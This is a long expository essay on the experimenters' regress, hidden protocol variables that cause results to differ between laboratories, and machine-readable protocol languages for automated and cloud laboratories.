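Zuppone (2018), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, separates two problems in Collins's argument. One is an endless chain, in which each experiment needs another experiment to check it. The other is a circle, in which scientists need a good detector to get the correct result but need the correct result to know that the detector is good. Zuppone thinks the circle is the deeper problem, because the chain ends as soon as scientists can learn the correct result in some other way. Most replies to Collins are attempts to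 find that other way.

### Does the skill matter once the experiment is done?

Franklin accepts that getting an experiment to work takes skill that people may be unable to describe. But he argues that they can show it has worked by using explicit strategies that anyone can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which sides with Franklin, describes several. Experimenters can rule out plausible sources of error one by one. They can check that an instrument shows a known distortion, such as the spectrum of the oil holding the sample. Sometimes the results are too orderly to come from a fault in the apparatus. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but it is unlikely to have produced spots that moved like a small planetary system.

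These strategies do not guarantee a correct result, and scientists have no formula for how many faults make a claim unbelievable. Franklin argues that the physicists' judgement was still reasonable. Anyone who examined Weber's program could see the programming error, regardless of their skill at suspending the detector's bars.

In a different reply, the philosopher Hans Radder argues that when scientists reach the same result through very different experiments, the result no longer depends on any one laboratory's skills. For example, physicists tested Avogadro's hypothesis through Brownian motion, alpha decay and electrochemistry, among other methods.

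Collins agrees that different methods can confirm a result but thinks they cannot refute one, because the new experiment may lack whatever made the first one work. On this view, a group that wanted to refute Weber had to copy his detector, and then everyone could argue about whether the copy was made skilfully enough. Kafka and Schnupp's detector was the closest to such a copy. Weber could still have found some difference between it and his own, but by then he would have had to say which difference mattered and why the critics' separate tests had missed it.

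### Calibration with pulses

Calibration is the most direct answer to the claim that people can judge skill only by its success. A spectrometer separates light by wavelength, and a chemist can test a new one on hydrogen, whose spectrum is well known. If the spectrometer shows the right lines, the chemist has reason to trust it with a substance nobody has studied.

Nobody could send a known gravitational wave through a bar, so Weber's critics gave it a surrogate signal, a small electrostatic pulse of known energy, and checked whether the detector registered it. They persuaded Weber to do the same. The critics' detectors found the pulses with the linear program, but neither Weber nor the critics could find them with the nonlinear program. This suggested that the critics' instruments were at least as sensitive as Weber's.

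Weber conceded that the linear program was better at finding short pulses. But the nonlinear program gave him a larger excess, so he concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses. In effect, he took his detections as real and used them to work out what the waves were like. Franklin thinks he chose his method of analysis by whether it gave a positive result. Collins thinks scientists often do this, because they decide whether something exists and what it is like together. If physicists had trusted Weber's detector, they might have treated the critics' failures to detect waves as information about the waves' frequency or length.

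Collins also thinks Weber made a tactical mistake by accepting the electrostatic test. Weber could have objected that the pulse pushes one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist raised this objection and tried to calibrate a detector with a small rotating bar, whose changing gravity would act on the detector. Weber's collaborator Sinsky had built a similar system earlier, although it could not run while the detector was collecting data. Even these tests used the gravity of a nearby moving object instead of a wave that had travelled through space, and Collins says Weber could have rejected them too.

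On his account, calibration helped to end the dispute only because physicists accepted that the pulse was close enough to a wave: "It is the control on interpretation which breaks the circle". Calibration always relies on some such assumption. Usually the assumption is too trivial to notice, but in a dispute people may question it.

Collins is right about the logic, but physicists who reject a test signal have to say how the real one differs, and others may be able to test their answer. Weber had suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal, which would make his bars more sensitive than anyone expected. To test this, the physicist Ronald Drever and his colleagues spent two months injecting pulses too small to cross the threshold, and none became detectable. They also sent trains of five equal pulses. If Weber was right, the first pulse would use up some of the stored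 energy and produce a larger response than the last, but the responses were about equal.

A determined defender of Weber could reply that Drever's pulses were artificial too, and that only a real wave would release the energy. Some doubt therefore always remains possible. But each such reply means abandoning a claim that physicists could have tested, and Weber's position became less plausible as he ran out of such claims.

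### Theory as an outside check

Zuppone's own solution to the regress is that scientists often have some idea of the right answer before they do the experiment. General relativity and astronomy put limits on how much gravitational radiation there could be, and Weber's rate was far above them. Waves that strong should also have come with other events that astronomers could see, but astronomers saw none. Physicists therefore had a reason to doubt Weber's result regardless of anyone's skill with a bar detector. Collins told Zuppone that theoretical arguments can settle some experimental disputes.

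If experimenters trust a result only when it agrees with theory, an experiment can never show that the theory is wrong. When Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation, they stopped looking for errors once they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Later physicists repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a different value. It is therefore safer to use theory as a reason to look harder for mistakes than as a reason to stop looking.

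Levine and others took Weber's claim seriously enough to build detectors even though theory counted against it, and their work produced the negative results and exposed the faults in his analysis. Theory alone would have been weak evidence against the claim, since someone could still have proposed that the signals came from a nearby source or covered only a narrow band of frequencies.

### An ancient problem

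Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins rediscovered an argument from ancient scepticism. The Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus said that any proposed standard of truth needs a further standard to justify it, and so on without end. Godin and Gingras think that Collins's regress has the same answer as the one given by the mitigated sceptics, who gave up on certainty but held that people can have better reasons for some beliefs than for others. Scientists can therefore agree because one side has the better arguments, even if those arguments are not conclusive.

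Collins replies that these forerunners predate controlled experiments. His version is also narrower. A general sceptic doubts thermometers and lasers as much as gravitational-wave detectors, whereas Collins accepts that everyone could see when a TEA laser worked. The mitigated sceptics answer anyone who demands certainty, but a physicist in 1973 only had to decide whether to believe Weber or another group. Being shown a programming error would help that physicist more than being told that certainty is unnecessary.

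### Calibration that depends on the result

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together near Geneva, sometimes calibrate an instrument with the thing they are measuring. To measure the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, they have to recognise sprays of particles that come from bottom quarks. Recognising these sprays better improves the mass measurement, and better measurements of top quarks help physicists recognise the sprays.

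The philosopher Slobodan Perović, whose work Zuppone discusses, concludes that Franklin was wrong to treat calibration as independent of the result. But Perović does not think the physicists are stuck in Collins's circle. The parts of their analysis help to check one another, and well-tested theories and values already known from other experiments limit how far the physicists can adjust one part to suit another.

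Perović's case shows that calibration can overlap with measurement without doing harm, but it is a much easier case than Weber's. Physicists had already observed the top quark at another collider and had a good idea of its mass before the Large Hadron Collider began work, whereas no one had detected a gravitational wave when Weber began looking for one.

### Deciding what counts as the same experiment

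In psychology, scientists may also disagree about what they are trying to measure. One example is the "Mozart effect", which the philosopher Uljana Feest studied. Potters's *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation* describes the case in detail. In the original experiments, people who listened to Mozart's Sonata for Two Pianos in D major did better on three spatial-reasoning tasks from an intelligence test than people who had heard relaxing music or silence. Other psychologists used different tests and could not find the effect. The original team replied that the effect applied only to one kind of spatial reasoning. Critics answered that it seemed to exist only in the laboratory that had discovered it, and some thought the cheerful music had improved scores simply by putting people in a good mood.

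Feest agrees with Collins that the psychologists were in a regress. They had no agreed theory of spatial reasoning for deciding which tests measured it. Franklin's strategies could not get them out of the regress, because carrying out a check also meant deciding what to measure.

But Feest thinks that Collins and Franklin both expect experiments to deliver a final verdict, and that scientists can make progress without one. In the debate over whether Mozart improves spatial reasoning, the two sides criticised each other and, in doing so, exposed and tested hidden assumptions, including some about mood and about different kinds of spatial reasoning. Most psychologists came to reject the general claim and went on to study narrower questions about music and intelligence. That looks more like success than a dead end, though it did not settle whether the original team had been right about the narrower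 effect.

In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, Feest argues that to call a second experiment a repeat of the first, a scientist has to judge which differences between the two do not matter, and that this judgement can be wrong.

Psychologists now have to make these judgements openly. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed people running replication studies in psychology and found them negotiating what should count as the same experiment or the same result. They drew on skill, experience, judgement and feeling, and also had to consider whether a replication was worth the effort. The paper compares them to ethnographers (people who study a community by observing it closely) studying their own science.

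A failed replication can also start an argument about competence like the one over Weber. Mindwise's *A flair for science*, from psychologists at the University of Groningen, quotes Jacob Jolij, who uses magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain. Jolij says that placing the coil, handling participants and designing the stimuli all take tacit knowledge, and that scientists should not accept a negative replication too hastily. The warning is fair, but a scientist with a false result could give it too.

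If the original scientists and the replicators agree before the experiment that the replication is good enough, the original scientists will look less convincing calling it incompetent after seeing the result. The agreement could still be mistaken, since both sides may be unaware of a condition that matters.

### What Franklin and Collins now agree on

Collins says that Franklin misread him, and that he never claimed Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. In 2016 the two published a paper together, which Franklin wrote and Collins commented on where they still differed. They agreed that accepting a scientific result always has a social component, and that their remaining disagreements were the kind historians normally have about methods and people's intentions.

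Franklin relied mainly on published papers, which leave out the personal side. He later heard critics speak much more rudely about Weber than they had in print. Collins relied mainly on interviews during the dispute, which record people's doubts while the outcome is still open but may give gossip too much weight. The two still disagree about Garwin. Collins thinks that Garwin's forceful language made people read the negative results as evidence against Weber, whereas Franklin thinks that the results together were enough evidence without him.

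These accounts can be partly reconciled. Weber's critics had good reasons, and Garwin may have made other physicists willing to act on them in public. Collins's evidence is strongest on when and how the dispute ended. It is weaker on whether a different ending would have been just as reasonable, because showing that would require explaining both the faults in Weber's analysis and the six failed searches.

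### When the regress arises

The regress is a serious problem only when the phenomenon is new, so nobody can say what a good experiment should find, there is no test signal that both sides accept as a fair substitute for the real thing, and groups that seem competent have reported conflicting results. The TEA laser did not meet the first condition, the top quark met neither of the first two, and Weber's waves met all three, at least until he accepted the electrostatic pulses.

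Most robot-run experiments so far do not meet the conditions for the experimenter's regress. OpenAI's model designs experiments for Ginkgo's robots to make more protein, and chemists can check the measurement by testing it on a known amount. Researchers can check quantum dots by shining light on them and measuring what they emit. Google's prototype came closer to the regress when it wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement, but researchers already knew how to test whether a molecule recognises its target.

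The dispute over the A-Lab's materials was about whether they were new, and outside scientists could examine its X-ray data to judge that. Chemists can also test an X-ray instrument on compounds whose structure they already know. The A-Lab's mistakes were therefore more like Weber's programming error than like the argument over his pulses, since people could find them without first making the materials by hand.

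Robots that study living cells are a harder case. Suppose Eve tests a published claim that a drug changes the behaviour of cancer cells, and finds no effect. The scientists who made the claim might say that the robot grew the cells badly. Eve's operators could show that it detects the effect of a well-known drug, but the original scientists could reply that their effect is subtler and that the well-known drug's effect is a poor substitute for it. Weber could have made the same argument about the electrostatic pulses. A second robot would not settle the dispute if the original scientists believed that both robots handled cells in the same wrong way.

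The regress also arises only when someone disputes a result. If a robotic laboratory discovers a faint new effect with equipment that nobody else has, and no one tries to repeat the work, no conflicting result will start a dispute. Under those conditions, Weber's claim would have lasted longer, and his mistakes might never have come to light.

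## Hidden variables in experimental protocols

When results conflict, the two sides sometimes accept each other's competence and look for what they are doing differently, instead of reaching a stand-off like the one over Weber's bars. The cause may be a detail so ordinary that nobody thought to write it down, such as stirring speed.

A hidden protocol variable is a condition that affects the result but that the written protocol omits or describes vaguely. The inductance of the TEA laser's transformer was one until a physicist noticed that it mattered. Once somebody has found a hidden variable, adding a sentence to the protocol may be enough to deal with it, whereas tacit knowledge is an ability and still takes practice to acquire.

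Hidden variables and tacit knowledge overlap when the variable is somebody's habit. If a student picks up an experimenter's gentle way of stirring and neither of them realises that it matters, the stirring speed is a hidden variable, and the student's ability is what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge.

### Stirring breast tissue

In 2014 William Hines, Mina Bissell and colleagues described a disagreement between two laboratories collaborating on human breast cells, one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the other at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Both laboratories separated the cells by treating the tissue with collagenase, an enzyme that breaks down the material holding cells together. They then labelled the cells with fluorescent antibodies, and a machine sorted them by how they glowed. Each laboratory got a consistent pattern of cell types, but the two patterns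 differed.

Good Science Project's *Hot Dogs, Cancer Cells, Replication, and AI* (2024) recounts how researchers tried to find out why two laboratories' results differed. For a year they compared instruments, tissue sources, growth media, enzymes, antibodies and staining methods without finding the cause. Then they worked side by side, watching every step, and found that one laboratory stirred the tissue at 300 to 500 revolutions per minute for six to eight hours, while the other stirred it at 80 revolutions per minute for 18 to 24 hours. Nobody had mentioned this because stirring seemed too routine to matter. Each laboratory got consistent results on its own, so neither could have found the problem by repeating its own experiment.

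The Good Science Project doubts that "tacit knowledge" is the right name for this. A stirring speed is easy to write down, but it can take a year to discover that it matters. Collins's broader definition covers such cases, but distinguishing missing facts from missing skills is useful in practice, because a better protocol could replace the visit if only a fact is missing but might not if a skill is.

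Written instructions for isolating cells from tissue often combine gaps that a number could fill with steps that need trained judgment. *Purification of cells from primary human breast tissue*, a public protocol from the Polyak Lab at Dana-Farber, lists catalogue numbers for the enzymes but describes the stirring only as "constant agitation". Digestion takes two to eight hours, and the experimenter has to check the liquid under a microscope and stop before the clumps break up into single cells. The protocol could specify a stirring speed, but recognizing when to stop takes a trained eye.

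*Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compared ways of digesting mouse breast tissue and found a slow overnight method easy to adopt, while fast methods from published papers gave poor results. It concluded that the fast methods were hard to use without every detail from the people who devised them, not that they were wrong. In *Reproducibility and Consistency of Isolation Protocols for Fibroblasts, Smooth Muscle Cells*, a team had to guess the enzyme concentrations, shaking speed and centrifuge setting of a published method for isolating vaginal cells, and could not repeat it. The original work had also used rabbits, so the team could not tell whether a missing number or the species explained the failure.

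Nobody knows how common hidden variables are. The Good Science Project cites a large effort to repeat 193 cancer-biology experiments from 53 papers, which managed to repeat only 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 original descriptions had enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the authors. Papers therefore omit many details, but many of those details probably make no difference to the result.

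Finding the stirring speed did not settle how to identify breast cells. Ten years later, *Comprehensive identification, isolation, and culture of human breast cell types* (Thi, Del Toro and colleagues, 2024, with Hines as senior author) reported that contradictory claims persisted and that the field had no accepted set of markers for telling the cells apart. It also reported that using one antibody to pick out luminal cells, which line the milk ducts, was common practice but missed some of them. The sorting machine would have put most of the missed cells in with a different type. Two laboratories that stirred at the same speed and used the same single antibody could therefore misclassify the same cells.

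### Identical cells, drugs and instructions

Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, controlled many possible causes of variation between laboratories in advance. Five American research centres measured how eight drugs affected the growth of MCF 10A cells, a widely used line of non-cancerous human breast cells. All five received identical cell samples, the same stocks of drugs and growth supplements, and a detailed protocol.

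They also used a measure that allows for cells growing faster in one laboratory than in another. If x₀ is the number of living cells when the drug goes in, x the number of treated cells about three days later, and u the number of untreated cells at that time, the growth-rate value is

GR = 2^(log₂(x/x₀) / log₂(u/x₀)) − 1

A GR value of 1 means the drug had no effect on growth, 0 means the cells stopped multiplying, and a negative value means fewer living cells remain than at the start. If 1,000 cells become 4,000 without the drug but only 2,000 with it, GR is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The GR50, a measure of the drug's potency, is the concentration that brings GR down to 0.5.

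In the first round, the centres' GR50 values differed by up to 200-fold. The researchers had hoped that comparing the data would show why, but they found that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible". One centre therefore studied the experiment systematically in its own laboratory, and found several causes:

- One centre had not counted cells under a microscope. It had measured ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and assumed that less ATP meant fewer cells. But some drugs change a cell's size or metabolism without killing it. The two methods gave maximum effects that differed by 0.61 for the drug etoposide, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1, but by just 0.03 for neratinib.
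- Another centre's image software counted dead cells as living ones and counted some cells with several nuclei more than once.
- Cells grew unevenly across the plastic plates, partly because liquid evaporated faster near the edges. The pattern could change with the batch of plates, even from a single supplier.

Stocks of the cells from different laboratories varied less than a single stock did when different centres tested it, although the researchers had expected genetic differences between stocks to matter a good deal.

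The team also found an error that had caused no disagreement between the centres. Dasatinib's effect seemed to level off when they tested it up to a concentration of 1 micromolar, but at higher concentrations the cells began to die. All five centres had used the same range of doses, so a range that was too narrow could have given them all the same wrong answer about the drug's maximum effect.

Two years after the first round, the lead centre repeated the measurements with new batches of plates, media and serum. An experienced scientist did one set, and a newly hired technician who had never done this kind of experiment did another. The technician's results matched the earlier ones, and about 90% of the GR50 estimates had a standard error of at most roughly 1.5-fold.

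This is good evidence that a beginner can learn a difficult procedure quickly once somebody has worked out which details matter. It is weaker evidence that the written protocol was enough, because the technician trained at the centre that had spent years perfecting the experiment. The protocol did contain advice that usually passes by word of mouth, such as leaving freshly filled plates on the bench for 20 minutes because vibrating incubator shelves can make the cells settle unevenly. Robots dispensed the drugs and washed the plates, so the technician did not have to learn to do those steps by hand.

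All five centres then repeated the experiment, following the protocol as closely as they could. Their results agreed much better than before but still varied more than results within the lead centre. The standard error was up to about 2.5-fold for 90% of the GR50 values. The largest identifiable source of error was the ATP method, which one centre was still using. Niepel and colleagues blame the remaining disagreement on the cost of equipment and on the belief that counting cells is too simple for the method to matter.

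Hidden variables can also turn up within one laboratory. Larsson, Engqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of cell viability assays to improve replicability and reproducibility*, tested cancer drugs on breast-cancer cells and got curves in which more than 100% of the cells seemed to survive low doses. They had dissolved the drugs in DMSO, a solvent that harms cells, and the comparison cells, which got no drug, had received more DMSO than the cells on the lowest doses. Giving each dose its own matching solvent control fixed this. They also found that diluted drugs stored in plates for as little as 48 hours, even in the freezer, lost enough liquid to evaporation to become noticeably more concentrated. This would have been harder to notice, because it would not have produced such an obviously impossible result.

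### Four laboratories and one catalyst

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026) describes how four groups at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Stanford, Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara tested a rhodium catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step towards making fuel. They wanted to combine their data to train an AI model to predict how well catalysts would work.

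The groups used the same catalyst and protocols they had agreed beforehand, but produced different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. SLAC's announcement gives no figure for the disagreement, so readers cannot use it to make a comparison with the 200-fold spread in the drug study. The disagreement was large enough that the groups decided a model could not learn from the four data sets as they stood.

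The groups went through their methods and found a handful of differences. How hard each group shook or stirred the mixture was among the most important. After they standardised further, their results became more consistent, though the announcement does not claim that the differences disappeared. The team recommended closer agreement on reactor design and operation, which suggests that improving the written procedure alone would not have been enough.

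Robert Rioux, a co-author at Penn State, calls this the first comparison of its kind for solid catalysts to measure the uncertainty between laboratories, according to Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026). The stirring matters for AI because a model trained on data from many laboratories could attribute differences between laboratories to the catalysts. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help.

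### Worms that live longer in some months

Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips expected to find hidden variables, which had taken the drug and catalyst groups by surprise. The three researchers' laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, test whether chemicals lengthen the lives of *Caenorhabditis* worms, which live for about three weeks. The US National Institute on Aging set up the programme in 2013, partly because other laboratories had been unable to reproduce so many claims about ageing.

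The three laboratories spent more than a year on pilot experiments and discussed their methods "in excruciating detail", as the University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast* quotes them. By the end they had almost removed the systematic differences in how long their worms lived.

In *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017) recorded the lifespans of about 21,000 worms from 22 strains and calculated how much of the variation came from each source. Genetic differences accounted for about 20%. The laboratories did not differ on average, but particular strains lived somewhat longer in one laboratory than another. These strain-specific differences between laboratories accounted for about 7.5% of the variation, and for 5.1% in a later study, *Metformin treatment of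 diverse Caenorhabditis species reveals the importance of genetic background*.

About 15% of the variation came from differences between repeats in the same laboratory. Repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as switching to a different species. In one strain, the worms in a batch either mostly lived long or included many that died early, with nothing in between. The researchers ruled out the person doing the work, the site, the batches of plates and reagents, and the overall temperature and humidity as causes. They suspected some unmeasured condition, though some of the variation may simply be part of how worms age.

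Standardising the protocol did not eliminate hidden variables. It removed the differences between laboratories, but something still varied in much the same way inside all three. The programme handles this by repeating its experiments many times. By December 2024 it had tested more than 75 compounds in 891 trials and found 12 that reliably lengthened median lifespan by at least 20%, according to Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues (2025), in *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*. It has also moved away from testing plant extracts and other mixtures whose composition varies, because nobody could be sure of repeating such a test exactly.

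### How to trace a disagreement

These searches use much the same method, although not every group needed every step or took them in the same order.

1. *Exchange materials.* If a result moves with one laboratory's cells or chemicals, the cause is probably in them. If it stays with the laboratory, the cause is more likely to be the equipment, the procedure or the surroundings. Niepel and colleagues did this in advance by sending everyone the same supplies.
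2. *Swap one step at a time.* Someone runs both versions of a step side by side in one laboratory and keeps everything else the same. This is how the lead centre showed that measuring ATP was no substitute for counting cells.
3. *Watch each other work.* A visitor can notice a difference that neither laboratory had thought to list.

Swapping steps is the most rigorous part, but it works only on steps that somebody suspects. The Good Science Project imagines an experiment with 50 things to get right, where scientists know only 40 of them. Swaps can check those 40. Watching people do the experiment is slower and less systematic, but it can reveal some of the other ten, as it did with the stirring of breast tissue.

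A step that makes no difference in one test may matter in another. Someone who compared the two ways of counting cells using only neratinib would have concluded that they were interchangeable, and would then have badly mismeasured the effect of etoposide. Checking every step against every drug and cell type would take too many experiments, so laboratories have to choose which combinations to test, and they may leave out ones that matter.

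Bissell's *The risk of the replication drive*, published in 2013, the year before the stirring story appeared, advised scientists who could not repeat a result to write or telephone first, and then to visit the original laboratory or invite someone over, at their own expense. The drug company Amgen had confirmed only 11% of the important cancer studies it tried to repeat, despite attempts to contact the original authors and exchange materials. Bissell thought the figure might have been much higher if companies had sent people to the original laboratories.

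She may be right, but a higher figure would not necessarily mean that more of the original findings were true. A visitor who learns to get the same result may have learned the right technique or copied a mistake. The method shows why two laboratories disagree, but somebody still has to decide which was right. That was fairly easy in the drug study, because counting living cells is more direct than estimating their number from ATP. With the breast tissue, fast and slow stirring gave different mixtures of cells, and knowing the cause did not by itself show which mixture was closer to the original tissue.

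### Would robots have found them?

Robots would probably have shortened the search in the breast-tissue case if both laboratories had used them. A motorised stirrer needs a set speed, so each laboratory would have had that speed on file, and the two could have found the difference in an afternoon by comparing files.

But if both laboratories had bought the same robot and run the same program, they would probably have agreed from the start. Nobody would have learned that stirring matters, and both would have kept describing breast tissue as it looks at one stirring speed. The narrow dose range in the drug study was the same kind of mistake. Robots help to expose a hidden variable when laboratories compare results from different settings, but keep it hidden when every laboratory uses the same setting.

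Robots can also vary settings deliberately, far more often than people would have the patience for. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that tried about 1,200 recipes in 3,000 hours, varying 12 settings in a process for depositing catalysts with an electric current. Such a laboratory could easily have tested several stirring speeds, but only if somebody had put speed on the list of settings to vary. A condition outside the list either stays fixed or drifts unnoticed. Laboratories could set aside some robot time to vary conditions they believe are irrelevant. That would cost money, and Niepel and colleagues estimate that making a large drug study reproducible already adds about 20% to its price.

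Automation both helped and hurt in the drug study. A dispensing robot could place doses randomly across a plate, so uneven growth no longer biased the results in one direction. Doing this by hand would be slow and error-prone. But automated software counted dead cells as living. Microscope manufacturers often build such counting routines into their own software, where users cannot easily inspect or standardise them. Automation can therefore replace a person's unrecorded habit with a manufacturer's unrecorded choice.

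The issue is becoming practical in catalysis research. In October 2026 SLAC (2026) announced that it would lead a US Department of Energy project on autonomous discovery in catalysis, two months after publicising its trouble with stirring. If several automated laboratories contribute data, their builders will have to choose between making the machines identical, which gives tidier data, and keeping some differences, which could help them notice effects that the tidier data would miss.

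Replacing people with machines can also remove a hidden variable without anyone noticing. The Good Science Project tells the story of Vienna Sausage, a Chicago company that moved its hot-dog factory into a modern building. The ingredients and process stayed the same, but the hot dogs came out pink instead of red and lacked their usual snap. The company searched for the cause for a year and a half, until some workers began telling stories about Irving, who used to carry the uncooked hot dogs to the smokehouse through a maze of warm corridors and past the boiler room. The half-hour trip had warmed the meat before cooking, but in the new building the hot dogs went straight into the smokehouse. Vienna Sausage found the missing step only because people who remembered the old factory still worked there. Moving an experiment from a bench to a robot could lose a step in the same way.

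## Protocols written for machines, and cloud laboratories

When a written method is vague, people fill the gaps without noticing, as the two breast-cell laboratories did when each settled on its own stirring speed. Before a robot can run an experiment, somebody has to fill those gaps by writing a machine-readable protocol, a set of instructions in a formal language that laboratory equipment can execute. The protocol has to specify details that the original experimenter may have judged by eye.

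### Turning "add slowly" into numbers

Suppose a published method tells chemists to add an acid slowly to a powder and stir until the powder dissolves. A chemist would pour in a little at a time, watch the flask and stop when the liquid looked clear. A machine needs something more like this (the values are invented for the example):

| Words in the method | What the programmer has to supply | Example |
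|---|---|---|
| "Add" | The source, the destination, the amount and the tolerance | 20 mL from bottle 3 to the reactor, within 0.2 mL |
| "Slowly" | A flow rate, and a limit on whatever slow addition is meant to prevent | 1 mL a minute, pausing if the flask goes above 25 °C |
| "Stir" | A speed and a starting time | 300 revolutions per minute, from before the first drop |
| "Until dissolved" | A measurement, a threshold and how long the reading must hold | Cloudiness below a set value for two minutes |
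| Nothing | What to do if the powder never dissolves | Stop after an hour and alert someone |

"Slowly" is hard to translate for a machine because chemists usually write it without giving the reason. If acid must be added slowly to keep the flask from overheating, the temperature limit matters most, and the machine can add the acid as fast as that limit allows. If the aim is to keep acid from collecting in one spot before it mixes, the flow rate and stirring matter more. A programmer who doesn't know the reason may have to ask the original chemist.

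Even moving a liquid takes several choices. Opentrons' *Liquid Class Definitions*, part of the manual for its pipetting robots, requires every description of how to handle a type of liquid to include how fast the pipette draws it up, how fast the tip enters it and where the tip sits when it releases it.

A machine needs a sensor to follow an instruction such as "until dissolved." Without one, the programmer has to replace the instruction with a fixed time, which may be too short if the next batch of powder is coarser. Leonov, Hammer and Cronin (2024) connected sensors and analytical instruments to the Chemputer, a modular robot for making chemicals, so that it could adjust a procedure as it ran, following rules fixed beforehand.

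### Four languages for four jobs

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow built the Chemputer and then developed XDL, the Chemical Description Language, so that chemists could program the machine without knowing how its pumps and valves worked. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) introduced XDL with 44 main steps, including "add", "separate" and "evaporate". An XDL procedure refers to a "reactor" rather than to a particular piece of glassware.

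A separate file describes the robot as a graph of its modules and their connections. A program called a compiler combines the two files and breaks each chemical step down into operations that the robot can carry out directly. It also adds steps needed only because of the hardware. Liquids in the Chemputer share the same tubing, for example, so the compiler works out when to rinse it and with which solvent.

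Writing formal protocols usually takes programming skill, so Mehr and colleagues also built software that translates published methods into XDL by matching patterns in the text. It processed 523 of 559 published procedures without a fatal error. Some translations still contained mistakes, and the team warned that chemists could not trust them blindly. Other groups have since used language models for this translation, according to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025).

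Autoprotocol, a language for biology experiments, works closer to the instruments. One example in its documentation gives instructions to seal a plate with foil at 165 °C for 1.5 seconds and then spin it at 1,000 times the force of gravity for a minute. The programmer gives those numbers but leaves some other settings to "vendor defaults". Two laboratories could therefore run the same file with different settings that neither had chosen.

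LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, came out of a US defence research programme in which more than 20 organisations, several with different robots, had to share protocols. Bartley, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols*, explain that Autoprotocol files name every well on a plate individually and list steps in a fixed order with no branches. LabOP protocols can branch, and software can convert them into Autoprotocol, code for an Opentrons robot or written instructions for a person.

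Their test case was a simple procedure for calibrating an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs. The experimenter puts water in four wells of a "96 well plate" and a silica suspension in four others, then measures all eight. A technician would use any suitable plate, but instructions for an Opentrons robot must specify the brand, because plates differ slightly in shape. LabOP's software looks up which plates the laboratory has and picks any that fits the description. That is probably harmless with water and silica but might not be with living cells, since Niepel and colleagues found that uneven growth could vary with the batch of plates.

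SiLA 2 is a standard for communicating with instruments. *SiLA 2 Add-on*, a manual from the equipment maker CETONI, describes how each device lists the commands it accepts, the information each command requires and the readings it can provide, such as its current temperature. One program can then control instruments from different manufacturers. The standard does not cover combining instruments into an experiment, according to the documentation for SiLA 2 Manager, a program that does this.

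| Language | What it describes | What the new laboratory still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| XDL | Chemical steps in general terms | Which modules do each step, and how they connect |
| Autoprotocol | Operations on particular containers and wells | Settings left to the manufacturer |
| LabOP | Biological steps for people or robots | The brand of plate and the code for its own robot |
| SiLA 2 | The commands and readings of one device | The whole experiment |

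Bartley and colleagues found that low-level protocol languages, which specify each operation closely, were too tied to one laboratory to move easily to another. More general languages are easier to move, but people or software at the receiving laboratory have to make the choices that the file leaves out.

### Running the same code somewhere else

To test whether a protocol transfers, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends running the same experiment on two different platforms, deciding beforehand how close the results must be, and separately measuring the labour, data and calibration that the second platform needed. Without an agreed margin, a team that got a 53% yield on one robot and 44% on another could call the result either a success or a failure. Even a clear success would show only that the protocol worked on that second platform.

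Most of the early evidence comes from one laboratory. In its first demonstration, the Chemputer made the anticonvulsant rufinamide with a yield of 46% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 38% by hand, according to Chemistry World. Mehr and colleagues later used XDL to make 12 compounds from published methods, including the anaesthetic lidocaine at 53%. These results show that a robot can follow a chemist's procedure, but they don't show that the same code will work on another laboratory's robot.

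Another of the 12 was Dess–Martin periodinane, a reagent whose preparation chemists had struggled to reproduce. The Chemputer made it with a 52% overall yield. The team then wanted to confirm that the reagent worked by using it in a reaction, but the original paper did not give detailed steps for its test reaction, so they had to use one from another paper. Writing a procedure in a formal language makes a missing step obvious, but it cannot recover a step that the author never recorded.

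Mehr and colleagues also ran XDL on a second robot in their group, with a completely different set of basic instructions. It could not heat or filter, so it could run only some procedures, and the team used it to make a metal-oxide cluster very different from lidocaine. The test showed that the language could control two kinds of machine, but not that one procedure would give the same yield on both. *Chemistry Lab Automation via Constrained Task and Motion Planning* (2022) describes a robot arm that took XDL instructions and planned its own movements. This is further evidence that the language does not depend on the Chemputer's pumps and tubing.

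The most relevant test is a 2024 study in Nature Synthesis, *Universal Chemical Programming Language for Robotic Synthesis Repeatability*. The Cronin Group announced that XDL protocols had moved between robots, laboratories and countries to complete three synthesis projects, which is the kind of evidence the earlier work lacked. However, the announcement omits the yields and the effort needed to prepare each robot, so it does not show how closely the results agreed or how much help was needed to run the code.

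A robot's success at a new site can depend heavily on adjustments made there. In a biology experiment, *WetRobo* (2026) tested robots on removing caps in two laboratories whose grippers and cameras were set up differently. A model trained on demonstrations in the first laboratory worked there but failed in the second. Codex, an AI agent that writes software, succeeded in both by adapting its code on site.

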